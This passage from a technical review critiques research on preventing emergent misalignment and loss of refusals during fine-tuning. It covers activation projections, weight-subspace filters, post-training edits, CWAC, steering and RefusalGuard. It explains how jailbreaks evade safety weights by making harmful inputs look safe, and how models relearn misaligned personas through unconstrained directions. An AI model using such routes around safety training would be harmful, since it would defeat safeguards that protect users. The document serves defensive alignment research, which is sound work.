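The equation shows that the indirect route exists, but not that training used it. To find out, one could measure how far the hidden states moved along the persona directions in the runs with filtered gradients. If they moved about as far as in ordinary training, the indirect route would be a good explanation. If they hardly moved, the misalignment must have come from changes along other directions.

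A leak in the filter could also explain the null result, since Adam can move filtered updates out of the allowed subspace. Nadaf does not report leakage for these runs, but a large leak is unlikely because the same kind of filter kept updates almost entirely out of a different subspace in another experiment.

### What the activation projection removed

The projection also removed the behavior in the training data, so it would not help a model learn a narrow task safely. The model gave good financial advice even after training on bad financial advice. Nadaf had required the narrow behavior to stay within five points of its usual level, but it fell by 90 points.

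That drop is not independent evidence of what the projection removed. The judge's alignment rating determines both scores, so anything that raises the rating everywhere will eliminate both kinds of bad answer. A harmless fine-tuning run still scored 100% on its task under the same projection, but that score has the same problem because success there meant giving aligned answers.

The projection may have removed a tendency toward misalignment, or the model's ability to take on any bad character. Or the model may have learned to give bad advice, but in a form that appears only when the projection is on. Testing the trained model with the projection still in place would help check this. Nadaf didn't test the projected model's general ability either, although its answers were coherent.

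The random-subspace control is weaker than it looks because four random directions hold only about 0.08% of a hidden state's energy on average, and the persona directions hold much more. Removing the persona directions therefore disturbs the model more, whatever they represent. A better control would remove equally active directions unrelated to character. Nadaf did test whether overlap with a direction for the model's usual assistant character explained the result. The persona directions had an average cosine of 0.565 with that direction, but removing only the part perpendicular to it still prevented all misalignment.

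The two interventions used different sets of trainable matrices, so each result is comparable only with its own control. The difference between 0.0% and 26.6% therefore doesn't measure how much better it is to constrain activations than weights. All these results also come from one model.

### Weight edits after training

Nadaf also tried three edits that required no further training, all using the persona directions or closely related ones. None removed the misalignment selectively. Nadaf evaluated these edits by measuring the probability the models assigned to prewritten misaligned and aligned answers, and did not test the answers the models would write themselves.

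One edit deleted the persona component, which made up only about 0.3% of each update, from three published models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. If that figure refers to energy, it is close to the 0.23% expected for 12 random directions. Deleting so small a component could hardly change much, even if the hidden states had moved far along the persona directions.

Another edit was meant to remove a general tendency toward misalignment from the original model while preserving its ability to portray a bad character. The model's preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.23 nats (units of log-probability), and its preference for convincing bad characters over refusals fell by 0.46 nats, so the edit reduced misalignment no more than it reduced the ability it was meant to preserve.

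The third edit deleted the persona subspace from six output matrices of the original model. Nadaf then added the leading persona direction to the hidden states and measured the dose needed to bring back the preference for misaligned answers. The dose was the same as before the edit, and the response to each unit was 21% stronger. Nadaf concludes that the edit suppresses the behavior without removing it.

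The edit is very unlikely to succeed in this test. Adding a direction by hand bypasses the matrices that the edit prevents from writing it, and the later layers can still respond to it. The edit also covers only six of the model's 96 such matrices, so the other 90 could still write along the persona directions. That would explain why about 97% of a newly extracted persona subspace lay inside the one the edit had removed. Editing all the matrices, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal, would be a much better test of weight edits.

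Nadaf also gave the edited model a prompt designed to invite bad behavior. According to the main text, the model's preference for misaligned answers then passed the threshold for counting the behavior as having returned, but according to the appendix it did not. This result is therefore poor evidence that a hidden tendency survived the edit.

### A subspace built from the weights

A different weight constraint had some effect. Nadaf found eight output directions, called the "write core", that the updates of the three published models used heavily. In an ordinary fine-tuning run, 17.1% of the energy of the $B$ matrices lay in these directions, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. Applying the gradient filter to the write core cut that share to 0.08%.

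The model's preference for misaligned answers fell by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 when the filter blocked eight random directions. The result is weak, with a p-value of 0.052 when each prompt counts once, and small compared with the roughly 30 nats by which narrow training had raised the same preference in the published models. The misaligned share of answers the model wrote itself fell from 22.6% to 20.9%. Nadaf did not score the answers from the random-direction run, so this drop could come from constraining any eight directions.

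The write-core constraint did much more damage to the model's ability to portray bad characters. The model's preference for such text over a refusal fell from 9.31 to 3.50 nats, while the random constraint left it at 9.56. There was only one run of each kind, and every filter was at full strength. A weaker filter might have shown whether misalignment could fall without this loss.

If training depended on these directions, blocking them should have had a large effect, since they normally hold 17% of the update. The effect was small, which resembles Poppi and colleagues' finding that when they froze the weights responsible for an attack, the attack caused the same harm through other weights. The choice of weight subspace may still matter, because the filter had a measurable effect when applied to the write core and none when applied to the persona directions. But the evidence for the write-core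 effect is thin, and the two experiments used different main measures.

Nadaf interprets the persona subspace and the write core as two aspects of one structure, but did not measure their overlap. Both lie in the same 5,120-dimensional space, so the overlap would be simple to calculate. A high overlap would be surprising, since the published updates had a large share of their energy in the write core and very little in the persona directions.

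### When the input no longer triggers refusal

Intact safety weights may not help if their input changes. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied how this happens with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They trained small models on an artificial language in which some combinations of task and subject counted as unsafe. They then taught the models to reject those combinations and examined how this safety training changed the weights.

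The weight change acted mainly on unsafe inputs. Suppose it equals $u a^{\top}$, with $a = (1, 0)$, so that it adds $u$ times the first coordinate of the layer's input. For a plain harmful request with the input $(2, 1)$, it adds $2u$, which is enough to cause a refusal. For a jailbreak with the input $(0.1, 2.2)$, it adds only $0.1u$. The safety weights are the same in both cases, but the jailbreak barely activates them.

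Jain and colleagues found this pattern in successful jailbreaks, whose activations closely resembled those of safe inputs. Scaling the safety update above its trained size made the model with the weakest safety training more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved its performance on safe inputs. This fits the example, since a larger $u$ partly makes up for a weak response. Most of the detailed evidence comes from the artificial language, but safety training also separated safe and unsafe inputs in experiments on Llama-2 and Llama-3.

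Fine-tuning could have the same effect as a jailbreak if it changed earlier layers so that ordinary harmful requests reached the safety weights looking like safe ones. Protecting only the safety weights would then fail. Jain and colleagues didn't test this possibility, and it can't fully explain why refusals weakened in Cao and colleagues' models, which still distinguished harmful from harmless requests internally.

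### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng and colleagues argue that a defense has to constrain both weights and activations. Their method, Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints (CWAC), combines the null-space projection of gradients with a penalty on changes in activations. To build the penalty, they train a sparse autoencoder on the model's hidden states and select 100 features tied to its responses to harmful prompts. If $z_b^0$ contains the original values of these features on harmful prompt $b$ and $z_b$ contains their current values, the training loss becomes

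$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{b=1}^{N}\lVert z_b - z_b^0\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is the number of harmful prompts in the batch and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The penalty leaves the other features free to change.

They argue against relying on weight constraints alone because the term $W_0\,\Delta h$ can change a layer's output whenever its input changes.

As with GuardSpace, this objection applies to a single layer but not to a fully constrained network. If $\Delta W\,h_0 = 0$ for every trained matrix and nothing else changes, each layer passes its original output to the next, so there is no activation drift to constrain.

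This layer-by-layer reasoning fails for the constraint in Nadaf's experiment, because $r^{\top}\Delta W = 0$ preserves only one component of each output. The other components can change, and later layers can turn those changes into changes along $r$. GuardSpace and CWAC constrain the response to particular inputs, which protects the whole output. SaLoRA protects only chosen output directions, so later layers can still turn changes in other directions into changes along the protected ones. This may be one reason for its poor results in other groups' tests.

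Peng and colleagues' concern does apply to partial constraints, including their own. Theirs covers only one feed-forward matrix in each of the middle layers, so the rest of the model can still change.

Neither constraint guarantees safety on new prompts. Peng and colleagues make this point about activation constraints, and it applies equally to null-space projection because that method also relies on recorded prompts.

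They tested each constraint separately after fine-tuning on movie reviews, news topics and math problems. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts. The averages are calculated from the individual task scores because two of the published averages don't match those scores.

| Model | No constraint | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
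| Llama-3-8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 64.8% | 19.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

The weight constraint was better than the activation penalty in all 12 combinations of model and task, the reverse of Nadaf's result. The two results are compatible because the weight constraint here protects whole outputs on harmful prompts, while the activation constraint is only a penalty. Still, activation methods aren't always better. Using both constraints was safest on average in three models, but on Mistral the weight constraint alone was safer.

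The accuracy scores make it doubtful that the runs differ only in their constraints. In every model, math accuracy was 7 to 10 points higher with the activation penalty and the weight constraint together than with the weight constraint alone. The combined method was also more accurate on average than training with no constraint. There is no obvious reason why penalizing activation changes on harmful prompts would improve math. The runs may differ in some other setting, which could also have affected safety.

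Projecting every trained matrix would be the natural test of whether the activation penalty is necessary. It would not require a sparse autoencoder, which took about 6.5 hours to train, while CWAC's projectors for Llama-2 took 18 minutes to compute. If adding the penalty still improved safety, the likely reason would be approximation errors or unfamiliar prompts.

### Activation methods that failed

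Steering a model away from a bad trait during training can make the trait stronger. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model, and its misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. Steering by a random vector of the same length lowered misalignment. Each condition was run only once, but a simple calculation shows how the failure could happen.

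Suppose the training data reward a persona coordinate of 5 in the hidden state. The table shows what the weights have learned to produce after the developer trains with the intervention on and then switches it off.

| Intervention during training | Coordinate the weights learn to produce |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Subtract 3 | 8 |
| Add 3 | 2 |
| Project the coordinate to zero | No reward for any particular value |

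If the persona direction is subtracted during training, the weights learn to produce more of it to compensate, and the excess remains after training. Adding the direction supplies part of the change that the weights would otherwise learn, so they learn less of it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues add their persona vectors in this way to prevent bad traits. Projection always sets the coordinate along the direction to zero, so increasing it during training cannot lower the loss. Drake and Eberstadt also tested projection at two model sizes, and it reduced misalignment in both.

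Penalties have failed in a different way. When Chen and colleagues penalized movement along a trait direction, the model learned the trait through other directions. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) penalized internal features associated with misalignment, but the misalignment returned during a second pass over the data. Constraining activations can therefore have the same weakness as freezing weights, because the model can learn the behavior another way. Nadaf's projection still worked after two passes, but it might fail with longer training.

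*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, the closest method to Nadaf's projection. The method projects chosen directions out of the activations throughout training, and it reduced misalignment by about a factor of ten. The directions come from comparing a model before and after it became misaligned, so a developer has to train a misaligned model first. Nadaf's method doesn't require this step because its persona directions come from the original model.

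### Protecting refusal without changing the weights

*RefusalGuard* penalizes changes to activations along refusal directions instead of removing a component from the activations. It freezes all the original weights and trains small modules that edit the hidden states at selected layers. Before training, it extracts a few refusal directions from the aligned model. It then adds $\lambda\lVert P\delta\rVert^2$ to the training loss, averaged over the edited positions and summed over the selected layers, where $P$ is the projector onto those directions and $\delta$ is an edit to a hidden state.

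After training on ten harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate on AdvBench of 70.5% with LoRA and 0.9% with RefusalGuard. Its math accuracy was 76.0% with LoRA and 67.0% with RefusalGuard. After harmless training on math problems, the attack success rate was 36.0% with LoRA and 3.5% with RefusalGuard, and math accuracy was less than two points lower with RefusalGuard. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the refusal directions, because RefusalGuard also replaces weight updates with edits to the hidden states.

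A separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B changed only the strength of the penalty.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Attack success | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 78.1% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 77.6% |
| 0.10 | 12% | 77.2% |
| 0.50 | 7% | 74.9% |

The penalty made the model safer, and most of the improvement came with little loss of task performance. But a penalty on random directions might also reduce harm by shrinking the edits, and *RefusalGuard* doesn't include that control or compare the method with a weight projection.

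RefusalGuard's success is somewhat surprising, because it restricts only the direct contribution of each edit and leaves the indirect route open. An edit with no component along the refusal directions can still pass through the frozen weights and change activations along those directions in later layers, as $r^{\top}W_0\,\Delta h$ describes. Nadaf's weight filter had a similar limitation and prevented none of the harm, whereas RefusalGuard prevented most of it.

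The indirect route may matter less for refusal than for a persona, or small edits at a few layers may allow less of it than LoRA updates do. Training both kinds of adapter on the same data, with the same protected directions, would distinguish these explanations. Each adapter would also need a control run that protects equally active directions unrelated to safety.
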